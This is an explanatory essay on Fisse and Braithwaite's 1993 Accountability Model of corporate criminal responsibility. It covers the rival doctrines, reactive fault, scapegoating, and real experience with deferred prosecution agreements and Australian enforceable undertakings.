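# Fisse and Braithwaite's Corporations, Crime and Accountability (1993) and accountability inside AI companies

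## The problem the book addresses and the two answers it rejects

*Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993), by Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite, is about who should answer when a company breaks the law. Two established answers are individualism, the view that only human beings deserve blame or punishment for a company's wrongdoing, and enterprise liability, the view that the law should penalise the company and leave it to control its own staff. Fisse and Braithwaite think neither is enough by itself. They propose the Accountability Model, under which the law makes a company identify and deal with everyone responsible for an offence. The book predates the modern AI industry.

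Fisse, a criminal lawyer, was professor of law at the University of Sydney from 1985 to 1995 and then practised mainly competition law, according to Australian Competition Law's profile, *Brent Fisse*. Braithwaite is a criminologist at the Australian National University. According to the university's profile, *Prof John Braithwaite*, he is best known for his work on restorative justice, which brings offenders and victims together to repair a harm, and on responsive regulation, the idea that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. By 1993 the two had been writing together for ten years. Braithwaite's list of publications includes their 1983 book on publicity and corporate offenders and their 1988 *Sydney Law Review* article on individualism, collectivism and accountability, which is close to an outline of the later book. In *Maximal Accountability with Minimally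 Sufficient Punishment* (2022), Braithwaite credits Fisse with the lead on key ideas, though Fisse insists that they are jointly responsible for the model.

The 1996 paperback edition of Fisse and Braithwaite's book lists its seven chapters by title. The first sets out the problem, the second discusses individualism, and the third discusses enterprise liability. The fourth covers organisation theory, the study of how large organisations work. Fisse and Braithwaite present their own model in the fifth chapter, assess it in the sixth, and defend the possibility of responsibility for corporate crime in the last. They also draw from the two rival traditions a set of conditions that any way of allocating responsibility ought to meet. There are 20 of these conditions, according to an abstract by Prison Fellowship International.

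### The two problems

The book's opening chapter, *Crime, Responsibility and Corporate Society*, identifies two failures. Prosecutors usually take the short-cut of charging the company, because the people inside it are harder to prosecute. Once a court has punished the company, almost nothing in the law ensures that the company holds those people to account. In theory it will do so through its internal disciplinary system, but it can simply pay the fine and stop there, because that is cheapest or protects it best.

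Suppose a chemical company's plant discharges waste into a river. Inspectors can prove the discharge from water samples. To convict a person, they would have to work out who ordered it, who knew and who could have stopped it, and most of the witnesses work for the suspect. So the prosecutor charges the company, the company pays, and the regional director who cut the maintenance budget keeps the job. Fisse and Braithwaite accept that there may sometimes be good social reasons to depart from individual accountability. They object to departing from it by default, as happens here, where nobody decided that the director deserved to escape.

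### How the law pins a crime on a company

A company is a legal person, separate from its owners and staff, so a court can convict it. But most serious crimes require a particular state of mind, as fraud requires dishonesty. O'Sullivan notes in *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model* that the criminal law developed such concepts for human beings, who have minds. Because a company has no mind, courts have tended to attribute to it the state of mind of somebody who works there, and legal systems differ over whose state of mind counts.

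In much of the United States, the doctrine of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer") makes a company guilty if any employee, whether a clerk or a director, commits an offence in the course of the job and with the intention of benefiting the company. O'Sullivan traces the rule to a 1909 Supreme Court case against the New York Central railroad.

England used a much narrower test. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, sets out the traditional "identification doctrine" in *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022). Under this doctrine, a company is guilty of an offence that requires fault only if someone who represents its "directing mind and will" had the guilty state of mind. In practice, only a few directors and senior managers met that description, according to the Law Commission's project page, *Corporate criminal liability*. The test favoured large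 companies because they spread their decisions over many people. Slaughter and May's *Adding to the patchwork rather than wholesale revolution* describes a 2018 case against Barclays in which, on the particular facts, not even the chief executive and the chief financial officer counted as the company's directing mind and will.

By contrast, for strict liability offences, which need no proof of intent, English courts have generally been willing to hold a company liable for what its ordinary employees do. The river discharge would probably be one of these offences. The Law Commission reports a little over 5,000 convictions of companies and other organisations in the year to September 2020, about 0.6% of all convictions, and many of the 5,000 were for strict liability offences.

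Parliament has since widened the English test. In December 2023 companies became liable for economic crimes that their senior managers commit, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the rule to all offences (HSF Kramer, *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*). The extension took effect on 29 June 2026, and the senior manager must be acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority (rradar, *Crime and Policing Act 2026 corporate criminal liability*). Reasonable procedures are no defence for the company (Hargreaves 2026, *Section 250*).

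The reform makes companies easier to convict, which could make the prosecutor's short-cut even more tempting. However, to use the new rule a prosecutor has to show that a particular senior manager committed an offence, which is much of the work of charging that manager. Even so, neither the English rule nor the American one requires the prosecutor to charge the manager as well, or the company to discipline anyone.

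### Individualism

The case for individualism begins with the claim that organisations do not think, decide or act, and that only the individuals in them do. Donald Cressey, an American criminologist, held this view, and *On the Plausibility of Corporate Crime Theory* (Braithwaite and Fisse, 1990) examines his argument at length. For Cressey, treating the corporation as a person who behaves like ordinary men and women is a fiction that seriously hinders any attempt to understand white-collar crime. If he is right, companies make no choices, so it makes no sense to punish them for their choices.

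Fairness strengthens the case for punishing individuals, because a company pays its fine with money that would otherwise have gone to shareholders, staff or customers. Some of those shareholders may have bought their shares after the offence. A worker at another plant, who never heard of the river, may lose a job because of the fine, while the director who gave the order may have left for a competitor years ago. A prison sentence falls on the person who committed the offence, and no employer can serve it for them. Views of this kind have had a serious following in the United States. Beale and Safwat's *What Developments in Western Europe Tell Us about American Critiques* (2005) describes academic critics who would replace corporate criminal liability with civil liability for the company, criminal liability for individual agents, or both. John Hasnas, a critic whom Braithwaite cites, called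 his 2009 article on a hundred years of the American doctrine "The Centenary of a Mistake".

Fisse and Braithwaite agree with much of this. Their own first complaint is that guilty individuals escape. But they dispute, on two levels, that individuals are the only proper target.

The philosophical reply, which Fisse and Braithwaite give in *Making the Buck Stop*, is that responsibility is a tool for social control and does not depend on any metaphysical quality of the person who bears it. On that view, even if Cressey is right about minds, the question is whether a company can commit a crime and answer for it, and the 1990 essay concludes that it can. Ordinary speech supports this view. Cronin, responding to the Law Commission, observes that nobody finds it odd to say that a nation won a war or a team lost a match, yet many people still feel that a company cannot commit a real crime.

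How convincing this reply is depends on what one thinks punishment is for. Someone who wants punishment to prevent the next offence can accept it easily. Someone who thinks punishment is justified only because it is deserved, and that only a being with a conscience can deserve it, will feel that the reply doesn't address their objection. Fisse and Braithwaite answer that the more plausible theories of retribution apply to companies too. That is harder to establish than the claim about prevention, and the rest of their case does not need it.

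The practical reply concerns deterrence. Fisse and Braithwaite name five limits on what the threat of individual punishment can do. The first is enforcement overload, meaning that agencies have far more suspects than they can investigate one by one. In his later article, Braithwaite cites research showing that financial corporations average more than two offences a week, and he says that governments underfund the agencies that police companies.

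Outsiders also cannot easily tell who is responsible for what inside a company. Braithwaite and Fisse (1985), in *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime*, drew on interviews with 30 head-office executives at six large Japanese corporations and with civil servants in four ministries, and described four rules for deciding who takes the blame. Under "noblesse oblige" the titular head accepts strict responsibility, and under "captain of the ship" the senior officer at the site does. Under the third rule, responsibility falls on the person the company had named in advance as accountable for that kind of activity, and under the fourth, on whoever was most at fault. Depending on the rule a firm follows, any of four people could lose their job over the same spill. Only the fourth rule resembles the way a criminal court assigns blame, and a prosecutor cannot learn from an organisation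 chart which rule a company follows.

Individuals are also expendable. If a plant manager goes to prison, the company can appoint another with the same budget and production target. The people who could prevent the next offence may also work in a different part of the company from those who committed the last one. If a valve needs redesigning, for example, convicting the plant manager does not reach the engineers at head office who could redesign it. Finally, companies can shelter suspects, for instance by moving them out of the country. The closing chapter, Fisse and Braithwaite's *The Possibility of Responsibility for Corporate Crime*, describes an extreme case of a firm putting itself beyond reach, in which the bank BCCI arranged its affairs so that no national regulator was its home regulator.

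These five limits differ in strength. More money for investigators would ease the overload and might help with the opacity and the sheltering. It would not fix the separation of past offenders from the people who could prevent future offences, which remains even when the prosecutor convicts the right person. Braithwaite quotes a similar point from the legal scholar W. Robert Thomas, that "even a perfect enforcement system" would leave some of the blame for a harm unassigned if the law looks only at individuals. These limits explain why prosecuting individuals might deter less than its supporters expect, but they do not show how much less, or that it fails to deter.

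### Enterprise liability

The case for enterprise liability also starts from the fact that outsiders cannot see into a company, but treats this as a reason to leave internal matters to the company. The company knows who was on shift, holds the emails, employs the supervisors, and can demote or dismiss someone without proving anything beyond reasonable doubt. On this view, the state need only fine the company for the offence. A company that wants to avoid the fine will watch its own staff and discipline them wherever that costs less than the fines it expects to pay. The book's third chapter, *Enterprise Liability*, attributes the appeal of this approach to its promise of low cost and limited government intervention.

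The chapter discusses five contributions, most of them by economists and lawyers. Kenneth Elzinga and William Breit analysed monetary penalties in 1976, and Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell asked whether employees should also face fines and imprisonment when the company is already liable. Reinier Kraakman and Christopher Stone each wrote on corporate liability as a legal strategy, and the Pearce report on environmental protection favoured taxing harmful outputs.

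Enterprise liability is weakest where it relies on a fine to make the company discipline the people responsible. Suppose inspectors catch one offence in twenty, and the fine is $10 million. Preventing an offence then saves the company $500,000 on average (0.05 × $10 million). Dismissing a successful regional director may well cost more in lost business and severance pay, and a dismissed director may talk to the authorities. A company that counts only money would then keep the director and pay any fine. The managers who would have to order an inquiry may also be among the people it would expose. Fisse and Braithwaite's second problem is that nobody checks whether the company's interest in discipline matches the public's, as enterprise liability assumes.

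An economist would raise the fine. If each offence does $10 million of harm and inspectors catch one in twenty, a fine of $200 million ($10 million ÷ 0.05) makes the expected fine equal to the harm. The arithmetic is sound, but a fine of that size may exceed what the company can pay, and it hurts the same innocent shareholders and workers the individualist worried about. Braithwaite (2022) also finds little evidence that deterrent punishment of companies works, and much stronger evidence for detecting offences and then responding with a mix of measures, including punishment. That finding is evidence against any scheme that relies only on the size of the penalty, whoever pays it.

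### Fault that belongs to the company

Holding a company responsible alongside its people is easier to justify if we can say what the company itself did wrong. The American rule of vicarious liability does not do this because, as O'Sullivan explains, it holds a company liable for someone else's wrong. The identification doctrine treats the wrong as the company's own, but only by treating a few executives as if they were the company.

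Fisse and Braithwaite offer two forms of fault that belong to the organisation. One is corporate intention, meaning corporate policy. If the chemical company has a settled practice of discharging waste at night, the practice can outlast every manager who followed it, and it is reasonable to say the company meant to discharge the waste. The other is corporate negligence, an inexcusable failure to meet the standard that could be expected of a corporation in the same position. Maintenance staff may have believed that the operators checked the valve, while the operators believed that maintenance did. Perhaps no single employee was careless enough to convict, but a competently run chemical company would have made sure that somebody checked. Fisse added reactive fault, which concerns how a company responds once an offence has come to light.

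Australian federal law has since taken a similar approach. According to the Law Commission, it allows a court to attribute intent to a company by treating its policies and procedures as signs of its culture, so the company can be liable for acts that culture permitted or encouraged. Judges may not be able to apply such a test precisely. O'Sullivan finds culture hard to define, and finds that British courts still look for a person at fault, even under newer offences that direct attention to a company's procedures.

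Fisse and Braithwaite write that responsibility for a corporate crime may be corporate as well as individual, and they do not treat corporate fault as a substitute for individual fault. The company that discharged waste at night had a bad policy, but individual people wrote that policy, approved it or kept quiet about it.

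## How the Accountability Model works

The Accountability Model rests on the principle that everyone responsible for a corporate crime should answer for it. Braithwaite lists the company, the subunit where the offence happened, the board, individual executives, and outsiders who helped make the offence possible, such as auditors and ratings agencies. The law usually holds far fewer of them to account. In Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme, the law uses the disciplinary systems that companies already have, so that courts and companies work together to find those responsible.

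In a 1986 seminar paper, published in Grabosky's *Government Illegality* (1987), Fisse had already argued that improving individual criminal liability mattered less than harnessing "the police power of corporations", meaning their ability to investigate and discipline their own staff. Enterprise liability also depends on this power, but it relies on a fine to make the company use it. The Accountability Model requires the company to use it and then show a regulator or court what it did.

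Braithwaite says that most of the accountability he has in mind is neither punitive nor criminal. A company may dismiss, reassign or discipline an executive, and may itself compensate victims or pay a civil penalty. Laufer (2017), however, in *The Missing Account of Progressive Corporate Criminal Law*, describes the 1993 book as an early and prescient call for individual liability, and places Fisse and Braithwaite among writers who want accountability in the form of criminal liability. He is right that they want individuals to answer for offences, but most of those individuals would never go to court.

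In 2022 Braithwaite added a companion principle, minimally sufficient punishment, which calls for just enough punishment to prevent the crime that most threatens people's freedom. A society would find that level by reducing punishment step by step until crime starts to rise as a result. He expects that doing this for ordinary offenders would empty most prison cells. But he thinks every society still punishes the crimes of the powerful too little, so the same principle requires more convictions of companies and executives. The method is harder to apply to companies because so much of their crime goes undetected, and a rise in recorded offences might only mean that inspectors were looking harder.

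The case for including outsiders is partly practical. Braithwaite cites Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, where rules aimed at shipping companies almost entirely failed, while rules aimed at the firms that insured and classified the ships were 98% effective. An insurer can keep a ship in port by refusing to cover it. Mitchell's finding is a good reason to involve outsiders in prevention, but it doesn't justify blaming them, since the insurers had not spilled any oil. Any blame for an auditor has to be based on what that auditor did.

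### The legal package

Fisse and Braithwaite turn the principle into law with a set of devices that depend on one another. The enforcement pyramid sets the order in which a regulator uses them. It puts responsive regulation into practice by rising from persuasion to severe sanctions, and it is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. Braithwaite thinks the punishment at the top has to be heavy enough that people take the lower levels seriously, but it need not make obeying the law the profitable choice every time. In his later work, the top of the pyramid is mainly for incapacitation, or removing the offender's capacity to offend, for example by withdrawing a licence.

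The package also includes guidelines on whether to prosecute the company, individuals or both. Fisse suggests some of the considerations in his 1986 paper. He would charge the company where a case against individuals is too hard to bring, or where convicting a person would be harsh because the company had pressured them. He also discusses the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand airliner in Antarctica. Headquarters had failed to give the crew the correct navigational co-ordinates, and a Royal Commission blamed the airline's administrative procedures, not the staff in the flight operations centre. A case like that favours prosecuting the company. An executive who ordered staff to falsify records would be a much better candidate for personal prosecution.

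The model relies mainly on accountability agreements, orders and assurances. A company settles an agreement with the enforcement agency, a court imposes an order, and an assurance is a promise that the company gives. All three can require the company to discipline the people responsible as well as repair the damage. Fisse had earlier proposed a similar sanction, the "punitive injunction", which would make a convicted company set up a demanding compliance programme. He preferred it to a fine because it falls on management and is less likely to put workers out of a job. Gobert (1998), in *Controlling Corporate Criminality*, similarly argues that executives should not be able to delegate a company's community service to employees, any more than a convict may hire a substitute to serve a prison sentence.

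A case has to meet threshold requirements before an agency can use these instruments. Otherwise, an official with a weak case could threaten prosecution and get a company to discipline its staff for an offence nobody could prove.

The company must also name in advance who is responsible for carrying out what it agreed to do. If the work is late or dishonest, the regulator already knows whom to ask, and the company cannot claim that everyone thought someone else was responsible.

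Finally, the package provides for supervision, monitoring and safeguards against scapegoating, which matter because a company can comply only on paper. Laufer describes a "compliance game" in which companies spend money on compliance, officials accept the spending as evidence of good intentions, and neither side measures whether anyone obeys the law. Braithwaite has seen something similar in Australian care homes for the elderly, where consultants brought checklists and inspectors found the same problems on their next visit. He proposes publishing the monitoring reports so that residents, families and rival consultants can say when a reform has failed. He accepts that companies may need confidentiality when they look for offences the regulator does not know about, since publication would discourage them from looking, but this reason no longer applies once the regulator has found the offence.

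### Reactive fault

Criminal law normally judges a defendant's state of mind at the time of the offence. Fisse's doctrine of reactive fault also judges how a company responds once the offence has come to light. The company is at fault if it fails to respond responsibly, and the test is whether it shows good faith and acts to put the wrong right. Braithwaite lists the signs of failure: no repair, no reform, no monitoring of the reform, no evaluation of the monitoring, and a cover-up.

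Suppose a valve at a chemical plant fails and waste reaches a river, but nobody was careless enough to be convicted. The regulator writes to the board. Six months later the company has not repaired the valve, and someone has deleted the maintenance logs. The company's response is now part of its guilt. This part is usually easier to prove, because a court can easily establish what the board knew after the letter arrived, even if it never establishes what the company knew on the day of the spill.

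Some evidence suggests that companies care how their response will look. Braithwaite cites Waldman's research on antitrust cases, which found that the most costly of convicted companies' responses to prosecution came before the trial. Fisse and Braithwaite found the same in a new set of cases in 1983. One motive was to appear responsible in court. But these companies were responding to ordinary prosecutions, so the finding cannot show how much a formal doctrine of reactive fault would add.

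A company that planned a fraud should not be able to erase it with a prompt apology and a new training course. Braithwaite deals with this by combining reactive fault with punishment proportional to the original wrong. A good response can then reduce the company's fault without erasing the offence.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, including its figures and deadlines. A drug company tests a blood-pressure drug on 2,000 patients, and 14 of them develop liver damage. The company mentions only three of the 14 in the file it sends to the regulator. A statistician who has left the company tells the regulator about the other 11.

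The regulator has enough evidence to prosecute the company. This meets the threshold for an accountability agreement, and the regulator offers one. Within 90 days the company must investigate, identify everyone who contributed, discipline them, contact the patients and report. The agreement makes the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, responsible for the investigation.

In its first report, delivered on time, the company blames a trial manager for misclassifying 11 cases and says it has dismissed her and retrained her colleagues. An independent monitor reads the interview notes and finds that the investigators spoke to nobody above her. Her emails show that she twice asked the medical director how to record the cases. The report is a whitewash that worsens the company's legal position. The company was already at fault for concealing the results, and it now also has reactive fault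 because it knew about the concealment and protected the people behind it.

The regulator asks the chair of the board to a meeting. The chair says he trusts the general counsel. So the regulator moves up the pyramid and obtains a court order for a second investigation under the monitor's supervision. It warns that if there is another whitewash, the company will be prosecuted, the cover-up will count against it at sentencing, and its right to run trials will be suspended. Four months later the company sends a second report with these findings.

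| Who | Part in the offence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Trial manager | Misclassified 11 cases after asking for advice | Gets her job back, with a written warning |
| Medical director | Told her to record the cases as unrelated illness | Loses his job; the company sends the evidence to prosecutors |
| Head of product division | Ignored a warning because bonuses depended on the launch date | Loses her bonus and her post |
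| Outside research firm | Signed off data it had not checked | Loses the contract and faces its own inquiry |
| General counsel | Submitted the first report without questioning senior staff | Leaves the company |
| Chief executive | Did not know, but let safety reporting break down | Takes a pay cut and apologises publicly |
| The company | Filed false results, then shielded senior staff | Compensates patients, pays a civil penalty and publishes the report |

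Seven parties answer for the offence, and only the medical director is likely to face a criminal charge. A fine on the company might have left everyone except the trial manager in place. The outcome depends heavily on the emails, though. If the medical director had given his advice only in conversation, the monitor would have had the trial manager's word against the medical director's, and the first report might have stood.

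### Widening the circle

Braithwaite describes a real case, which he witnessed as a regulator, where the chair did help, unlike the chair in the invented case. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission was dealing with a company whose chief executive refused to cooperate in a restorative justice conference. Instead of going straight to punishment, the Commission persuaded the chair of the board to attend. The chair fired the chief executive and agreed to undertakings that Braithwaite judged tougher than anything a court would have imposed.

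Braithwaite draws a general rule from cases like this: when a conference fails, bring in more people before escalating. He suggests that holding ten kinds of actor accountable might multiply the preventive effect of detection by ten or more. That is a conjecture, but arithmetic shows why involving more people helps. If each of ten people has a 20% chance of putting things right, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one will do so is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The gain is smaller if their decisions are not independent. Ten managers who all fear the same chief executive may all stay silent, so talking to all ten may achieve little more than talking to one. That fear was less likely to silence the chair in the Australian case, who did not work for the chief executive.

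Many boards are less independent than they look. A corporate leader told Fisse and Braithwaite that some directors are the chief executive's "pet rocks". The Australian case shows that widening the circle can work, but it is a single success chosen by a supporter of the method, and we can't tell from it how often the chair sides with the chief executive.

### How companies allocate blame

The model leaves much of the discipline to companies, so it matters how they allocate blame on their own. Fisse and Braithwaite's main evidence on this is their 1985 study of Japanese companies, which sets out four rules for deciding who takes the blame.

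Braithwaite and Fisse concluded that all four rules can be unjust and ineffective when a decision is more or less collective. For example, the titular head may have known nothing, and the site officer may have been following orders. The person named in advance may have objected and lost the argument. If twelve people agreed to the plan, searching for the most culpable person singles out one and lets the other eleven go.

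The study then compared four ways of dealing with the mismatch between company practice and the law. Braithwaite and Fisse most favoured letting companies propose their own principles of accountability, which the law could then use as a basis. They least favoured making both companies and the law conform to a single ethical canon. Their interviews are good evidence that practice varies, but weaker evidence of how fairly companies treat people, because the executives they interviewed worked at head office. A plant supervisor who had taken the blame for a superior might have described the system differently.

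### Scapegoating

Fisse and Braithwaite judge their model by demanding standards, asking whether it reaches everyone responsible, protects the interests of individuals, keeps scapegoating in check, treats offenders equally, serves the different purposes of criminal justice and keeps up with the way companies behave and change. The model's breadth and variety help it meet several of these standards. They argue that the law needs a dynamic and diversified strategy because nobody can be sure which control will work in a fast-changing economy. The standards on scapegoating, individual interests and equal treatment are harder to meet.

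A company ordered to find culprits has a strong incentive to blame junior employees. Laufer has written about the perverse effects of pushing liability down the corporate hierarchy. He calls one form of this "reverse whistleblowing", in which top managers put disproportionate blame on lower-level employees. Scapegoats can also be senior. In research on the pharmaceutical industry published in 1984, Braithwaite found three companies with what he called a "Vice-President Responsible for Going to Jail". Leaving discipline to market pressure does not protect employees either. Gobert expects that when a heavy fine forces a company to cut jobs, the executives whose crimes made it liable will be the last to go.

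Braithwaite concedes that reverse whistleblowing is a profound challenge to any accountability model. Part of his response is that the chief executive almost always has to answer for something, at least for managing a company whose procedures failed. That makes it harder to close a case by dismissing one junior employee. But if chief executives routinely apologise and take a pay cut, as in the invented case, this may become a ritual that satisfies the regulator while a guilty divisional head escapes. Monitoring is a better safeguard, provided the monitor can interview people the company did not choose and compare their accounts with the documents.

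### Discipline without a court

An employee accused in court has a lawyer, a right to silence and a judge who has no stake in the result. In a company inquiry, the same employee may have to answer questions or lose their job, and the investigator works for a company that may benefit from a finding of guilt. Ordering companies to discipline people could therefore let the state punish employees without proving anything against them.

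Fisse's 1986 paper supplies part of a reply. Thompson had argued for stricter standards of criminal liability for individual officials, including liability for negligence. Fisse objected that requiring less fault for conviction would erode the protections that make individual criminal liability tolerable. He thought it better to apply the stricter standard to the organisation and spare individuals conviction. Companies also discipline staff already, often without outside supervision, so a supervised process could leave employees better protected than they are now.

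This is convincing where the penalty is a warning or a transfer, but much less so for a doctor or an accountant whose dismissal ends a career, which may hurt more than a criminal fine. If the state orders the discipline, it also becomes partly responsible for its fairness. At a minimum, an accused employee should be able to see the evidence, reply to it, and appeal to someone outside the chain of command. Each protection makes the inquiry slower and more expensive, and low cost was one reason for using companies.

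### Unequal treatment

If two managers at different companies hid the same test results, one company might dismiss its manager while the other transferred its manager to another city, and both companies could satisfy their regulators. A court would have to explain sentencing two identical offenders so differently. Fisse and Braithwaite would let companies propose their own principles, which makes such differences more likely.

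Fisse replies that the existing system already favours the powerful. He argued in 1986 that the larger the company and the more extensive the harm, the less likely any individual is to face criminal liability, because the investigation is long and complex. Moving scarce investigators from companies to individuals would make this worse, since they would spend years on a few defendants and leave the rest alone. Pursuing the company at least offers some hope that it will discipline many people internally.

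Braithwaite goes further and rejects consistent punishment as a goal. He wants everyone responsible to answer in some way every time, but the form of the answer can vary with what will prevent the next offence. Anyone who thinks equal wrongs deserve equal penalties will not accept this, because the two managers did the same thing and only one lost her job, even though both had to answer for it.

Company size creates a further inequality. In some American deals, prosecutors suspend charges while a company meets conditions. Braithwaite reports the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's comment that owners who manage their own firms are unlikely to cooperate with these deals, because the process tends to implicate them personally. In such a firm, the person who would have to run the investigation is also the main suspect, and there may be no independent chair to call. The regulator would probably have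 to prosecute the owner, while a manager at a large company who did the same thing might only lose their job.

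## What happened when the law tried similar methods

No country has adopted the whole Accountability Model, but several have tried parts of it. The biggest experiment is in the United States, where federal prosecutors settle many of their largest corporate cases out of court. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files charges but suspends them while the company meets certain conditions. Under a non-prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files no charges. In either case the company usually admits the facts, pays a penalty, helps the investigation and promises reforms. A company that breaks its promises faces almost certain conviction, because the prosecutor can use its admissions against it. Arlen and Kahan (2017), in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, give the example of Aibel Group, which lost its agreement in 2008, pleaded guilty to the original offence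 and had to pay $4.2 million.

Garrett (2023), in *Cleaning Up the C-Suite*, traces these agreements to a 1974 law meant to divert first-time and juvenile offenders from trial. Garrett is a law professor at Duke University who keeps a registry of federal corporate prosecutions. The agreements became common for companies after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was indicted over the Enron scandal and collapsed, leaving innocent employees without jobs. Braithwaite reports 18 agreements in the ten years before the collapse and 419 between 2002 and 2016.

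### Settlements with American companies

These settlements resemble Fisse and Braithwaite's accountability agreements because the company reforms itself and reports back under threat of prosecution. Their terms can be very detailed. In 2005 the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, accused of securities fraud, agreed to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, appoint a director prosecutors had approved, and pay for an outside monitor. Its chief executive and finance chief also had to make specific reports on sales and earnings to the chairman, the monitor and the financial regulator.

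Most settlements include no duty to deal with everyone responsible. Braithwaite cites a count of 414 individual prosecutions across 306 agreements, taken from Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015). All 414 people came from 104 of the companies, so prosecutors charged no individuals in about two-thirds of the cases. Most of the accused were middle managers, and only 26 were chief executives. Courts convicted 308 of the 414, and 128 of those went to jail.

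These figures cover only criminal charges, so they leave out people whom companies dismissed, demoted or moved. The model relies mainly on that kind of accountability, and companies sometimes impose it on many people. In 2016 the Justice Department declined to prosecute Johnson Controls over foreign bribery, noting that the company had parted with all 16 employees it found to be involved, including senior executives at its Chinese subsidiary. Garrett (2020), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, groups the case with others that show growing leniency. Fisse and Braithwaite could see it as an example of their model working, at least if somebody outside the company had checked that those 16 were the right people to hold responsible.

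### The Yates memorandum

In September 2015 Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, issued a memorandum telling prosecutors to give a company no credit for cooperating unless it handed over all the relevant facts about individual misconduct. This resembles the first step of the Accountability Model, in which the company finds out who was responsible. However, the memorandum left the next step to prosecutors, who would charge those people in court, and did not require the company to discipline anyone.

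The policy seems to have changed little. Garrett found no noticeable increase in individual prosecutions. From 2001 to 2018, prosecutors charged individuals alongside 134 of 497 agreements, or 27%, compared with 34% for the years up to 2014. Subtracting the earlier counts from the later ones leaves 30 of 191 agreements for 2015 to 2018, or about 16%. This figure is rough because prosecutors may charge people long after the company settles and the mix of cases may have changed, but it doesn't show a rise. The Justice Department relaxed the policy in 2018 and later restored it, and Garrett told the Senate in 2023 that he had seen no sharp change in outcomes with many of these shifts in policy.

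The memorandum may still have changed how prosecutors worked. An official quoted in The Nation said they now knew they would have to explain why charges against individuals were or weren't appropriate. But explaining a charging decision is much easier than winning a conviction. About 15% of the individual cases in Garrett's 2015 study failed, far more than is usual in federal white-collar prosecutions, and he points to the difficulty of proving intent inside a complex organisation.

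### Compliance for show

Prosecutors have much more consistently demanded compliance programmes, which are the training, monitoring and reporting systems meant to stop employees breaking the law. Braithwaite's figure of over 80% comes from Arlen and Kahan, who found such requirements in about 82% of agreements between 2008 and 2014, excluding antitrust and environmental cases. Just over 30% required an outside monitor. Braithwaite also reports, from Garrett's data, that only 55 of 255 agreements required the company to evaluate whether its programme worked.

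Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, explain why a company might avoid finding out whether its compliance programme works. A serious test could show that an expensive programme has failed, and the results could help a prosecutor or a plaintiff. So companies describe their training and staffing, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a programme works or only looks good. Almost all of the hundred largest American companies publicly described extensive compliance systems, but few disclosed any systematic attempt to measure their effects. Regulators also have reason to avoid testing, since a bad result would embarrass whoever had announced a tough settlement.

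Miriam Baer, whom Braithwaite cites, compares compliance programmes to used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for quality, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, if prosecutors give the same credit for a cheap programme as for a careful one, companies have little reason to pay for the careful one.

One of Braithwaite's remedies is to publish the monitors' reports, but that has met resistance. Siemens, which had paid over $1.4 billion in bribes worldwide, pleaded guilty in 2008 and accepted four years of supervision. When reporters asked for the monitors' reports in 2014, the Justice Department opposed their release, arguing in part that competitors would get a "free roadmap" to an effective compliance programme. As Garrett and Mitchell point out, it is hard to see why a prosecutor would want to keep such a roadmap from other companies. More recently,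 the department has begun asking companies for evidence that their programmes work in practice, including periodic testing.

Arlen and Kahan object instead that prosecutors impose these requirements on too many companies. If managers lose when the company loses, the threat of a larger fine should be enough to make them police their staff. That threat fails when senior managers personally benefit from weak policing, because the fine falls on the company. Arlen and Kahan think prosecutors should impose requirements only in that case, and that the agreement should either give precise duties to specific people who can expect to answer for them or move oversight to outsiders. Their argument is close to Fisse and Braithwaite's complaint about enterprise liability, and it supports naming responsible people in advance, but only for some companies. It is a theoretical argument about incentives, so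 it can't show how well such duties work in practice.

### Repeat offenders

Pfizer is the best-known example of a company that kept promising to reform. In a 2015 review of Garrett's book *Too Big to Jail* in The New York Review of Books, federal judge Jed Rakoff lists agreements in 2002, 2004, 2007 and 2009 over illegal marketing, each with stricter compliance terms than the last. The fourth carried $2.3 billion in penalties. A fifth followed in 2012, over bribes to officials in several countries. He says prosecutors did not charge the people behind the conduct in any of these cases. Rakoff calls all five agreements deferred prosecutions, while Braithwaite describes three "corporate integrity agreements" followed by one deferred prosecution. Braithwaite adds that the Justice Department opened another investigation in 2020.

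On either account, promises of better compliance did not stop the offending. Rakoff suggests that sending a few guilty executives to prison might do far more. Braithwaite thinks governments hesitated to punish Pfizer severely because it held patents on life-saving drugs. The agreements therefore lacked the discipline of senior people and the escalating response to repeat offending that the Accountability Model requires. Their failure is good evidence against repeatedly asking a company for the same promise, but it can't show that discipline and escalation would have worked.

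Repeat offending is also an imperfect measure, because large banks and drug companies have many employees who could break the law, and investigators watch a company more closely once it has been in trouble. Both factors could help explain why HSBC signed a new agreement over currency trading in January 2018, about a month after a five-year agreement over money laundering had ended, though the timing looks damning and Garrett treats it that way. Some of Pfizer's later offences came to light because senior employees reported them, so a reform that encouraged people to speak up could raise the number of recorded offences even as the true number fell.

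### Enforceable undertakings in Australia

An Australian enforceable undertaking is closer to what Fisse and Braithwaite had in mind. A company promises a regulator that it will repair the harm, change its practices and sometimes discipline people, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce the promise. Braithwaite describes early cases in which global insurers had defrauded consumers in remote Aboriginal communities. The companies accepted terms tougher than a conviction would have brought. They were under a real threat of prosecution, and some of their executives faced criminal convictions. He adds that companies would give up evidence against individuals only once it was clear that the company itself would be held responsible.

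Later undertakings in banking went badly. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in 2019 on misconduct in Australian financial services. Braithwaite says it found that the undertakings negotiated by the two main financial regulators were consistently soft on criminality, though he cites a journalist's book for this, not the report itself. Passages in Hodges (2020), in *Science-Based Regulation in Financial Services*, confirm his account in general terms. The Commission wanted regulators to go to court instead of relying on negotiated outcomes, because "adequate deterrence of misconduct depends upon visible public denunciation and punishment".

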